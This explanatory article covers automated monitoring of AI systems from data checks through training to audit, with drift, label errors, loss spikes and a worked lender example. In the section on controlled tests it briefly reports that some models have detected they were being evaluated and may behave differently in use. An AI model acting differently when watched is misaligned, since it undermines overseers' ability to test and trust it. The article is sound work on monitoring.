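# Automated monitoring of AI systems from data collection to audit, and the limits of evaluation after deployment

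## What does it mean to monitor an AI system automatically, from data to audit?

Automated monitoring of an AI system means that software repeatedly checks the system's data, training, live behaviour and records, and alerts someone when a result departs from what the operators expected. The system may be a predictive model, which turns inputs into a score or category, such as a credit score or a diagnosis, or a language model, which produces text. Either can develop a silent fault, in which it gets worse without crashing or producing an error message. For example, a credit model can misjudge every applicant and still return each score on time.

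Automated monitoring of AI systems grew out of software operations. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's handbook on keeping large services running, defines monitoring as collecting and displaying real-time quantitative data about a system. Its examples are mostly counts and times, such as queries, errors, processing times and server lifetimes. By 2008 software firms were settling on DevOps, which builds automated testing into every stage of writing and releasing code. MLOps later applied the same practices to machine learning, and firms have since proposed LLMOps for language models and AgentOps for agents, which are AI systems that take actions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces this history and adds that the older tools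 cover only a small part of what advanced systems need. Machine learning made monitoring harder because, as Breck, Cai and colleagues explain in *The ML Test Score*, it is difficult to specify beforehand what a given model should predict, and therefore difficult to write a test for it. Their paper lists 28 tests and monitoring needs drawn from production experience at Google.

In an invented example, a lender scores loan applications with a predictive model. It receives 10,000 applications a month, including 1,000 from one group of applicants (defined by age, sex or ethnicity, for instance). It approves 5,000 applications, and 250 of those loans (5%) end in default. The lender learns which ones 12 months after approval. The correct answer for a case, here whether the borrower defaulted, is its label, also called "ground truth" in much of the literature. At any moment the lender is waiting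 for labels on about 60,000 loans, and it will never get labels for the applications it refused.

### The parts of a monitor

Every monitor has a measured quantity, reference data, a threshold, an alarm and a planned response. Reference data come from a period or test that the operators judged sound, and new data count as normal or odd only by comparison with the reference data. The lender might measure the share of applications with a blank income field. If that share was 2% all last year, the lender could set the threshold at 4%, send the alarm to the team that runs the web form, and plan to pass the affected applications to a loan officer until the team fixes the form.

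Factories have long monitored production with control charts, which *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) adapts to hospital algorithms. A control chart plots a statistic over time between limits that mark its normal range. A value outside the limits sets off an alarm, and the hospital looks for the cause. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version at the Mayo Clinic, where 17 radiology algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week in total. The clinic sets limits for run counts using data from earlier years, and limits for scanner settings and patient demographics using the data from development. One week, the count for an algorithm that traces nerve pathways fell to zero because someone had changed the text description of a scan series and the routing rule no longer recognised the scans. Support staff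 ran the algorithm on request while colleagues rewrote the rule.

Setting the threshold takes two decisions, which are easy to run together. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, write the check as a choice between two hypotheses, where $M_0$ is the model's performance in the reference period, $M_1$ its performance now, and $\tau$ the largest drop the operator will accept:

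$$H_0: M_0 - M_1 \le \tau \qquad\qquad H_1: M_0 - M_1 > \tau$$

Choosing $\tau$ is a judgement about harm, and in a hospital it should reflect what counts as a clinically meaningful loss. The critical value of the statistical test is a separate cut-off that sets how strong the evidence of such a loss must be before the alarm goes off. With enough data, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 89.5% can be beyond doubt but too small to matter.

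A false alarm is an alert when nothing relevant has changed, and a miss is a relevant change that sets off no alert. If the lender's borrowers default independently of one another, chance alone will keep the monthly count of defaults between about 220 and 280 in 95% of months. An alarm set to go off above 260 defaults would do so in roughly a quarter of ordinary months. Raising the threshold to 300 nearly eliminates false alarms, but if the true default rate then rises from 5% to 5.5%, the alarm will fail to go off in about 94% of months. Feng and colleagues describe the usual compromise: cap the rate of false alarms, then minimise the delay in detecting important changes.

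Repeating a check makes a false alarm more likely. A monthly check with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time has a 46% chance of at least one in a year, if the months are independent. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) sets the alarm threshold by simulation. Its procedure runs the monitor on an artificial stream in which nothing changes and adjusts the threshold until the chance of any false alarm over the whole run is 5%.

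False alarms also cause people to miss real problems, because they stop reading the alerts. Google's chapter describes how alerts about Bigtable, one of the company's storage services, took up so much engineering time that the team often overlooked the few problems that affected users. Its rule is that every alert urgent enough to page an engineer should require action. *AI Application Operations* (2026) describes the runbook, the usual plan for that action, which names an owner and explains how to assess the fault and return to an earlier version. For AI agents, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends a response that grows with severity, from extra logging, to pausing the agent and asking a human to confirm, to isolating the system.

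### What each stage makes visible

During data collection, the lender can see inputs and, for old loans, labels. It can count missing values and wrong formats, and compare the make-up of the data with that of its applicants. There is no model yet, so the lender can't know anything about the model's mistakes.

Evidence is most complete during training. The lender can watch the model's error fall on the training data, compare it with the error on loans held back from training, and repeat the comparison for each group. Every loan has a label, but all of them are past loans to people the lender approved.

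After deployment, the system receives production traffic, which consists of requests from real users or other systems. Inputs, outputs, response times and cases where a loan officer overrides the model can be observed immediately, but accuracy cannot, because the labels are missing. Some monitoring is still possible without them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 studies of predictive and other conventional models, excluding language models, and found that nearly half described monitoring that needs no labels. However, those methods may not establish how accurate a model is.

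At the audit stage, an auditor can use logs, model versions, and records of past alarms and how people responded to them to check whether the monitoring itself worked. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) lists questions an outside assessor might ask an organisation's leaders, including who is monitoring the system, which risk thresholds are in place, and what would cause them to shut it down. A lender that kept no record of its alarms could not show an auditor how it had handled them.

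Writers use the word "monitoring" differently. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, observe that writers apply it to the whole lifecycle, including tracking metrics during training, but they use it only for the period after deployment. Monitoring can also be automated to different degrees. Naveed and colleagues distinguish fully automated monitoring from semi-automated monitoring, in which people take part. The Mayo Clinic's monitoring is clearly semi-automated, since software detects when a computer has run out of memory but a person has to notice when an algorithm has outlined the wrong region of a scan.

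### Anomalies, errors and bias

An anomaly is an observation that differs markedly from the expected pattern. An error is an output that does not match the label. Bias here means a systematic difference in how a model treats groups of people that unfairly disadvantages one of them.

An applicant to the lender who reports an income forty times the average is an anomaly, but the figure may be true and the model may correctly predict that the applicant will repay. If the model classes an applicant with a typical income and history as safe and that applicant defaults, the model has made an error even though nothing about the application was anomalous. If the model gives probabilities instead, a single default is little evidence of error. A 5% risk means that 5 in 100 such borrowers should default, so the error would show only if many more did, such as 10 in 100. An example of bias is a model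 that, among applicants who would have repaid, refuses 40% of a smaller group and 20% of everyone else. Each refusal can look ordinary, and so can the overall refusal rate for these applicants, which is 22% if the smaller group makes up a tenth of them.

An alarm can expose a real problem without being evidence against the model, as one at the Mayo Clinic did. Radiologists there accept or reject some algorithms' results in an image viewer, and one week the number of these interactions for a body-composition algorithm rose far above its upper limit. Cook and colleagues traced the peak to one new user, who wanted the results of a kidney-stone algorithm and was clicking on the wrong entries in the list. The clinic changed its training materials.

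### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in how those data relate to the correct answers. Here $x$ denotes the inputs, $y$ the correct answer, or label, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ the probabilities in the reference period and now. Dolin and colleagues, following earlier work, distinguish three cases.

- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes, $p_1(x) \ne p_0(x)$, while the chance of each answer given the input stays the same, $p_1(y \mid x) = p_0(y \mid x)$. The lender advertises at universities and receives more young applicants, who repay as often as young applicants always did.
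- Label shift: the frequency of each answer changes, $p_1(y) \ne p_0(y)$, while the inputs typical of each answer do not, $p_1(x \mid y) = p_0(x \mid y)$. The medical example is flu, which is commoner in winter but has the same symptoms.
- Concept shift, or concept drift: the same input comes to have a different correct answer, $p_1(y \mid x) \ne p_0(y \mid x)$. In the strict definition the mix of inputs stays as it was. Interest rates rise, and households that could afford their repayments last year no longer can, though their application forms look the same.

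These categories are idealised, and real changes can involve more than one. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift. As pay goes up, a model that rates people by income slowly fails. But if a given salary also buys less than it did, and so predicts repayment less well, the relation between input and label has changed too, which is concept shift.

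Label shift has a similar complication, because a change in the default rate changes the risk attached to the same application even if defaulters look the same as before. Suppose 60% of defaulters and 20% of repayers have irregular incomes. If 5% of borrowers default, someone with an irregular income defaults with probability 0.03/0.22, or about 14%. If the default rate doubles and those two shares stay the same, the probability rises to 0.06/0.24, or 25%.

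The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* suggests assuming covariate shift where the inputs cause the label, and label shift where the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. The chapter also explains why some assumption is unavoidable. If the pictures sent to a classifier stayed exactly the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped, the classifier would be wrong every time, and checking the pictures alone would not reveal the change.

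The terminology here can also be misleading. Naveed and colleagues call covariate shift "data drift", and at one point describe label drift as a shift in the model's predictions. Predictions are available immediately, so they are convenient to monitor, but their distribution can change even when the distribution of true labels does not.

### Controlled tests and real-world feedback

In a controlled test, the evaluator fixes the inputs, the comparison and the way answers are scored. Real-world feedback is evidence produced by use of the system, such as logs, outcomes, ratings, complaints and incident reports. Both can be collected before or after release, so release is a poor criterion for telling them apart. If the lender sends the same 200 made-up applications through its live system every night and compares the scores with a fixed answer sheet, it is running a controlled test in production.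 Google's chapter relies on tests of this sort to detect one important fault, a response that reports success but carries the wrong content. Complaints from a small trial before launch, on the other hand, are real-world feedback. Many authors still draw the line at release. Rao and colleagues, for instance, associate controlled environments with evaluation before deployment, which is when most controlled tests happen.

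Some methods are mixed, in that engineers choose the comparison and the metric but users supply the inputs. *AI Application Operations* describes canary releases, in which a new version serves a small part of the traffic, and shadow releases, in which the new version receives a copy of the traffic and nobody acts on its answers.

When an evaluator holds the inputs and scoring constant, a change in the nightly score must come from the system or its own randomness. But the test does not cover applications that nobody thought to include. Rao and colleagues give other limits of controlled tests: the same input can produce different outputs, real interactions vary more than a test set can, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. Feedback from use reveals some of what tests miss, and it often comes from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite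 a 2025 analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases.

### The state of practice according to NIST

NIST AI 800-4, written by Rao and colleagues and published by NIST in March 2026, is the broadest official survey of monitoring after release. It defines "post-deployment" as the period after an AI system enters at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. This definition is broader than automated monitoring because it would include a field study with interviews. However, the survey covers only the system and the components that interact with it directly, excludes measures of AI's spread through the economy, and focuses mainly on frontier generative systems.

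It is based on three workshops with practitioners in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into themes, and NIST staff sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. This work produced six categories. The lender's questions in the table are invented examples.

| Category | NIST's question | A question for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Do predicted and actual default rates still agree? |
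| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Does every application get a score within seconds? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Do loan officers understand the scores they override? |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Are applicants probing the form for answers that win approval? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Does each refusal carry the reasons the rules require? |
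| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Are refusals cutting a whole district off from credit? |

NIST's main finding is that "best practices, validated methodologies, and common terminology" are still nascent. NIST based this on what practitioners and authors reported and did not test any monitoring method. How often a theme came up shows how much attention it received, not necessarily how important it is. Still, the finding is believable, and other evidence supports it. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Naveed and colleagues tabulate dozens of metrics and tools, so there are plenty of techniques, at least for predictive models, but too little agreement on which to use and too little evidence that they work in a given setting.

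The difficulties NIST collected affect nearly every part of a monitor. Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to measure. They asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, which are the reference data, and wanted thresholds for how much deviation should trigger a review. They lacked good labels to score outputs against. One participant found it unclear even "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

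## Which faults can be caught in the data before training?

Software can find many faults in a training set without interpreting the data, because a missing column, a field full of blanks or a number in the wrong unit changes the table's format or statistics. Wrong labels are harder to find, and if people labelled one group more harshly than another, the statistics may look normal.

### Schema and range checks

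A schema lists a table's columns and the type and range of values each may hold. The lender's schema might require a unique number for every application, an age between 18 and 100, an income of zero or more, and an employment status from a fixed list. Software checks each new batch of data against these rules and flags any violations. Engineers often write the rules in tools such as Amazon's Deequ or Google's TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV).

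Tu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Auto-Validate by-History*, list the faults that commonly reach working systems, including missing columns, sudden blanks, unusual row counts and changed spellings, such as "en-gb" becoming "en-GB". Most of these faults raise no error. In one case at Google, a program that had recorded the age of web documents in days began recording it in hours. A 30-day-old document then had an age of 720, which disrupted the search ranking but would have passed a check that ages are positive numbers.

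Range checks can miss a change of unit too. Suppose the lender's web form starts sending monthly income in cents, so that $4,000 arrives as 400,000. If the lender has set the upper limit at 1,000,000 to avoid rejecting rare high earners, every income up to $10,000 still passes. A tighter limit would catch the fault but reject some applicants whose high incomes are real.

Writing rules by hand is also slow, since a table can have hundreds of columns. Deequ and TFDV can suggest rules from a sample, but *Auto-Validate* (Song and He, 2021) found that on Microsoft's production data, TFDV's suggestions caused false alarms on over 90% of text columns, and Deequ's on over 20%. Given a column of dates from March 2019, TFDV inferred that only those dates were valid, so the first date in April would have set off an alarm.

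### Comparing each batch with past batches

The lender can catch the change to cents by checking the batch as a whole. Each month, software computes a few statistics for every column and compares them with the same statistics from earlier months. If $Q_t$ is this month's value, $\bar{Q}$ the average of the past values and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, the usual measure of departure is

$$z = \frac{Q_t - \bar{Q}}{\sigma}$$

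Suppose mean income has averaged $4,000 over the past year, with a standard deviation of $50 from month to month. After the change, the mean is 400,000 and $z$ is 7,920. The lender blocks retraining, keeps the current model in service and has someone check the form.

If only 1% of applicants use the faulty form, the mean still rises to 7,960 and $z$ to about 79. The median would hardly change, and the share of blanks would not change at all, so it helps to compute several statistics. But a single application in cents among 10,000 adds only about $40 to the mean, less than one standard deviation, so nobody would notice it.

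Auto-Validate by-History sets its thresholds to keep false alarms within a chosen limit. By Chebyshev's inequality, a value drawn from any distribution with a finite variance has a chance of at most $(\sigma/\beta)^2$ of landing $\beta$ or more from the mean. To hold false alarms to 1%, the lender would need $\beta = 500$, which means accepting any monthly mean from $3,500 to $4,500. An average over many rows roughly follows a normal distribution, and assuming one narrows the range to about $3,870 to $4,130 for the same 1%. Both calculations treat the mean and standard deviation as known, but the lender has only twelve months of data to estimate them from. If a statistic grows steadily, as the number of applications might, the system uses the changes between batches instead.

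To choose among the many possible rules, the system then adds artificial faults of ten common types to the data and repeatedly picks the rule that catches the most additional faults for the false-alarm risk it adds. Tu and colleagues tested it on 2,000 columns from Microsoft's production pipelines, following each column over 60 runs, and it outperformed more than 20 other methods. They had few documented incidents to test on, so the test faults were similar columns swapped in for the real ones, or errors they had injected. The result therefore does not measure what share of real incidents the system would catch.

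### When is a change bad enough to block retraining?

At Meta, a model may use tens of thousands of columns and retrain every few hours or days. At least one column is nearly always broken, usually with little effect on the predictions. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes the risks of blocking retraining too often, which leaves an outdated model in service, or too rarely, which lets a model trained on bad data replace it. Testing the retrained model before deployment may not catch the fault, because the held-out test data probably contain it too. Meta had tried an alert for any column whose share of filled values fell by more than 30%, but engineers silenced it because it produced too many false alarms.

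Their system, GATE, works in four steps:

1. For each column and day, it computes the share of filled values, the mean, the standard deviation, the number of distinct values, the share taken by the commonest value, and the distance between that day's distribution and the previous day's.
2. It converts each statistic to a $z$-score relative to recent days.
3. It groups columns that tend to move together and averages their scores, so that a hundred columns derived from the same video-viewing log do not set off a hundred alarms.
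4. It compares the day's scores with those of the most similar earlier days on which nothing failed, and raises an alarm if the distance is too large. A Saturday can therefore match earlier Saturdays.

The case study used two Instagram datasets, each covering about a month and at least 20,000 columns. A failure was a measured problem with the model or its results, such as a jump in prediction error or a sharp fall in clicks. With thresholds set to catch 90% of failures, GATE's precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. It was 2.9 times as high on one dataset and 1.3 times as high on the other. The larger figure rests on few events, because failures occurred on only roughly five to ten days (17% to 33%), depending on how severe a problem had to be to count. On the other dataset, about half the days were failures, so even indiscriminate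 alarms would have been correct about half the time.

GATE also helped engineers find the causes of drops in performance. They had spent several days looking for the source of one drop before GATE showed that the columns in the most anomalous group were mostly audio features, which pointed to a bug in the app's sound.

### Checks written from the code that uses the data

Comparing new data with past data doesn't show which changes a particular program can tolerate. *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) addresses this by having a language model read the program that will use the data, work out what the program assumes, and write checks for those assumptions. In the paper's example, a training program divides each booking's revenue by the standard deviation of revenue. It crashes on a batch in which every booking brought in the same amount, because the standard deviation is then zero,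 even though each value is ordinary.

The evaluation covered 60 programs and 1,500 pairings of a program with a corrupted batch. The corruption was harmful to the program in 673 pairings and harmless in the other 827.

| Method | False alarms (of 827) | Misses (of 673) |
|---|---|---|
| Deequ | 693 | 113 |
| TFDV | 475 | 217 |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 276 | 140 |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 112 | 305 |

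Reading the code greatly reduced false alarms, but the version with the fewest false alarms let through 45% of the harmful batches. The results depended a good deal on the language model used, and both models in the table are now old. The test was also artificial, since a language model wrote the programs and the researchers injected the errors.

According to *A Model-Driven Pipeline for Data Quality Specification and Operationalization* (2026), the commercial tools Soda and Great Expectations now use AI to help draft rules from plain-language requirements, but turning requirements into checks that run is still largely manual.

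### Finding wrong labels

A wrong label can be in the right format and occur at a normal rate, so none of the checks above would find it. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a way to look for examples where a model predicts a different label with high confidence. If the lender trains a classifier to sort uploaded documents into payslips, bank statements and tax returns, this method could flag a document that staff labelled as a payslip but the model confidently classifies as a bank statement.

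1. The lender trains a model on part of the data and has it predict the rest, rotating the parts until every document has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each class $j$, it computes a threshold $t_j$, the average probability that the model gives to $j$ among the documents labelled $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j; x)$$

3. It checks which classes reach their own threshold for each document, and takes the most probable of them as the likely true class. Say the thresholds are 0.9 for payslips and 0.7 for bank statements. A document labelled "payslip" to which the model gives 0.20 for payslip and 0.75 for bank statement counts as a probable bank statement.
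4. It counts these disagreements for every pair of classes and scales the counts to match the number of documents with each label. This gives an estimate of the share of labels that are wrong.
5. It ranks documents by the probability of the given label minus that of the best alternative, here 0.20 − 0.75 = −0.55. If the estimated error rate is 3%, people check the lowest-ranked 3%.

Using a separate threshold for each class keeps documents from being wrongly assigned to a class just because the model is always overconfident about it. The method suits questions with a settled answer, but is a poor fit for the lender's default labels, because a borrower with a 10% predicted risk who defaults has an unlikely but correct label.

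### How many labels are wrong in well-known test sets?

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten popular test sets, then showed the flagged items to five crowd workers each. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, so the method is good for choosing which labels to check but unsafe for deleting data automatically. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the test sets, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% in QuickDraw, a set of doodles. It was 5.83% in ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers.

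These were minimum figures, because nobody checked the labels that the method had not flagged. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, used trained annotators to relabel the whole ImageNet set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, roughly double the earlier figure. A third of the images also showed objects from several classes, although each image had only one label. But Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared this relabelling with an earlier one and found that for 14% of images the two disagreed on whether the original label was right.

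Labels can also be missing. Pascal VOC is a set of images in which annotators draw boxes around objects. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that rechecking the images found 8.0% more objects in the training set and 9.2% more in the validation set. Confident learning as described above would not find these objects, because it can only flag labels that already exist.

Wrong labels are more common among the items that models get wrong. Guo found wrong labels on 61% of the ImageNet pictures that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, compared with 11.1% of all pictures. People who build a "hard" test by keeping only the items that models fail therefore also collect mislabeled ones.

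The same problem affects tests of language models. *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, contain errors. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review answers that automatic graders had marked wrong. In three benchmarks built from public exercises, 148 of the 152 audited cases (97%) were due to faults in the question, the reference answer or the grader. The audit of those benchmarks covered only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so this percentage may not hold for all recorded errors.

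Checking only the questions a model fails also misses cases where the model gives the same wrong answer as the answer key. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of questions about long documents, acknowledges that its overall error rate is unknown for this kind of reason and that measuring it would require a random sample. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised questions from fifteen benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguity. Leading models still failed some simple questions, including elementary word problems, and the faulty labels had hidden these failures.

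Correcting a test does not always change which model scores highest. In *From Small to Large* (2026), an AI auditor reviewed the answer keys of a medical test. Removing the 125 questions it flagged raised every model's score by two or three points but left the ranking almost unchanged.

### Missing groups and leaked test data

To check for under-represented groups, the lender compares each group's share of the training data with its share of the people the model will serve. For example, a group might submit 10% of applications but account for only 3,600 of the 60,000 loans in a year's training data, or 6%. In this case, the group is under-represented because the lender previously approved 30% of its applications and 52% of everyone else's.

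The number of loans in a group matters as well as the group's share of the data. With 3,600 loans and a 5% default rate, the lender can estimate the group's default rate to within about 0.7 percentage points. For a subgroup with 100 loans, such as young applicants from one district, the margin is over 4 points, and the lender can tell little about how well the model works for them even if their share of the data is right. The lender should therefore count both loans and defaults for combinations of characteristics.

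Test data leak when test cases or their answers appear in the training data. A model with a true accuracy of 80% will score 82% if 10% of the test cases are copies of training cases it has memorised. Exact copies are easy to find, because software can reduce each record to a short code and look for codes that match. Finding near copies requires a search for long shared passages or very similar content, which may still miss a paraphrase or translation. *From Small to Large* reports that one published medical test contains ten pairs of identically worded questions, and that four of these pairs also have identical answer choices.

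A table can leak information even if it contains no copies. If the same person applies twice, both applications should go on the same side of the split between training and test data. A column for "reminder letters sent" would reveal the outcome the model is meant to predict, because the lender fills it in after a missed payment. Dropping every column whose value the lender would not have when it makes the decision prevents this second kind of leak.

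### Labels that pass every count

Suppose loan officers mark applications as "suspicious" and the lender uses those marks to train a fraud model. The data contain 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B, with no blanks or duplicates, and officers marked 100 in each group. All 100 marked applications in group A were fraudulent, but 50 of those in group B came from honest people. The groups have the same size and share of suspicious labels, yet officers wrongly marked about 5% of the honest applicants in group B and none in group A.

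Confident learning may not help here, because it assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, and here that chance also depends on the group. If the officers' mistakes followed a pattern, such as distrusting cash income only in group B, a good model would learn the pattern and predict the same wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues found some evidence of this with other systematic errors in their 2021 study of test sets, where larger models reproduced such errors more than smaller ones did. A fraud model that copied the officers perfectly would also score 100% on a test that the same officers had labelled, and measures of fairness between groups would have the same flaw.

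Asking more officers may not help either. Volkov and colleagues note that a majority vote reduces random errors but does not correct a bias that the annotators share. Their own annotators all had a European background, and they acknowledge that this may have affected how the team interpreted some classes, such as the abaya, a robe worn mainly in parts of the Muslim world. The lender needs evidence from outside the original labelling. If investigators re-examined 50 randomly chosen "suspicious" applications from each group without knowing which group each application came from, they would confirm all 50 from group A and about 25 from group B.

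### Screening for harmful content

Developers of language models also screen training data for harmful content. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) and Clarke and colleagues (November 2026) found that harmless-looking data can still damage a model.

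## Which faults can be caught while a model is being trained?

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. At each step the model makes predictions for a batch of examples, and software measures how wrong they are and changes the parameters to reduce the error. The measure is the loss, commonly

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

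where $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to the label of example $i$. If the lender's model gives a borrower a 5% risk of default, that loan contributes 0.05 to the sum if the borrower repays and 3.0 if the borrower defaults. Language models use the same formula, with the next piece of text as the label.

Software logs the training loss at every step and, less often, the validation loss, which it computes on examples held back from training. It usually logs the size of the gradient too. The gradient measures how the loss would change with a small change in each parameter, and an unusually large one can move the parameters far from good values. Hardware errors go into a separate log.

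### Spikes, plateaus and gaps

A spike is a sudden jump in the loss. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes a rule that flags any loss more than five standard deviations above its recent level. The threshold has to be high because the check runs at every step. If the noise were normally distributed, a threshold of five standard deviations would produce about 0.3 false alarms per million steps, while a threshold of three would produce about 1,350. Most of the model's spikes came in the first 40% of training.

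Many loss spikes are harmless. *COPUS* (2026) distinguishes narrow spikes, which pass within a few steps, from wide ones, which need intervention. Engineers usually intervene by returning to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. Google's engineers did this for roughly 20 spikes while training PaLM, a 2022 language model. Each time, they went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch that had set off the spike. But skipping data may not remove the cause. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found that avoiding particular examples or batches left a model prone to further spikes, because the fault lay partly in its parameters or in the running averages that control the size of each update.

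Some spikes may be predictable. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) studied one transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and found that several statistics of the loss, including its roughness, gave advance warning of all 23 spikes. The largest recent parameter update gave warning of only 15.

A plateau, where the loss stops falling, is harder to interpret because the model may have learned all it can from the data, the updates may be too small, or a bug may be keeping them from reaching the model. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the loss of BloombergGPT, a financial language model, stayed flat for seven days before the developers noticed.

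A widening gap between training and validation loss suggests overfitting, in which the model learns details of the training examples that don't hold for new ones. Suppose the lender's training loss falls from 0.18 to 0.12 while its validation loss rises from 0.18 to 0.21. The model is now worse on new loans than a rule that assigns every borrower a 5% risk, which would have a loss of about 0.20. The lender should go back to an earlier checkpoint.

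Training loss can exaggerate an improvement even without overfitting. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open language models, reports the effect of halving the batch size in three small models. The final training loss fell by 2.7%, 5.1% and 3.4%, while the validation loss fell by 1.1%, rose by 0.1% and fell by 0.4%, respectively.

### Copies that stop matching

Large models train on hundreds or thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. Engineers split the biggest layers of the network across GPUs and put a full copy of some small layers on each one, and those copies must stay identical.

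In 2022, during the training of BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, copies of the same layers on different GPUs stopped matching. The software was supposed to shrink overly large gradients before each update, but a bug made it do so on only the first GPU for these layers. The bug produced no error message and had no visible effect on the loss. The developers discovered it after 10 days, while investigating something else. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the mismatched copies raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

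Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent training errors with known causes. User code and training frameworks each accounted for 32% of the errors, and mathematical routines and hardware each accounted for 12%. In one case, a user had forgotten to clear the old gradients before computing new ones. The sample consists mostly of well-documented reports from the code-sharing site GitHub, so it may not reflect how common each cause is in large private runs.

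### Checking rules that a correct run should obey

TrainCheck, a system by Jiang and colleagues, checks the training process for broken rules instead of checking the loss for odd values. It infers the rules from programs believed to work correctly, such as official tutorials.

The tool first records which functions a program calls and how the model's parameters change. From these records, it fills in five templates to produce candidate rules. One template states that two variables always hold equal values, and another that certain functions run in a fixed order. For each candidate rule, the tool collects cases where the rule held and cases where it failed, then searches for a condition that separates them. If it finds none, it discards the rule.

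For the BLOOM bug, the candidate rule was that layers on different GPUs have equal parameters. This held for copied layers but failed for split ones, so TrainCheck added the condition that the layer must not be marked as split. The candidate rule failed 38 times for every time it held, so a method that kept only the most common patterns would have discarded it. TrainCheck needed only a healthy run on two GPUs to infer the rule.

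Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on reproductions of 20 real silent errors. It caught 18, each within one training step of the fault first taking effect. Detectors that looked for spikes, bad trends and anomalies in the loss, accuracy and gradient size caught two of the 20 between them, both in models that had stopped learning. The two errors TrainCheck missed were a miscalculated step count that ended training early and a bug that left some parameters out of the saved checkpoint.

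TrainCheck would probably catch fewer than 90% of new faults, because six of the 20 errors came from the 88 that the researchers had studied when designing the templates. Its rules also depend on suitable examples. When it learned from five randomly chosen tutorials, it caught on average 76% of the 18 errors it had caught before. The comparison with the loss-based detectors is still convincing, because the BLOOM case shows that a serious bug can leave the loss looking normal.

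In programs without known bugs, TrainCheck's false alarm rate stayed below 2% when it had learned from five or six similar programs. But in one investigation of a real bug, it reported 100 violations, of which 48 were irrelevant, many because the example program used a different kind of network. Checking 100 rules usually slowed training by less than 2%. TrainCheck is poor at finding badly chosen settings, such as updates that are too large, because it stores a short code for each block of numbers, which shows whether two blocks are equal but not whether their values are sensible.

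### Hardware failures and silent data corruption

Hardware faults routinely interrupt large training runs. *MoFa* (2025) cites the best-known example, Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, which had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and hardware caused 78% of them. Faults in the GPUs' main memory were the largest category, at 22.9%.

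Meta's production data implied that a training job on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job took up to 10 minutes, leaving 8 of every 18 minutes (44%) for training. Meta's new method raised that share to 80% by restarting only the affected group of machines while the others continued. Recovery can also be largely automatic. At the AI company Poolside, software pages an engineer only when it fails to resume a run, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026).

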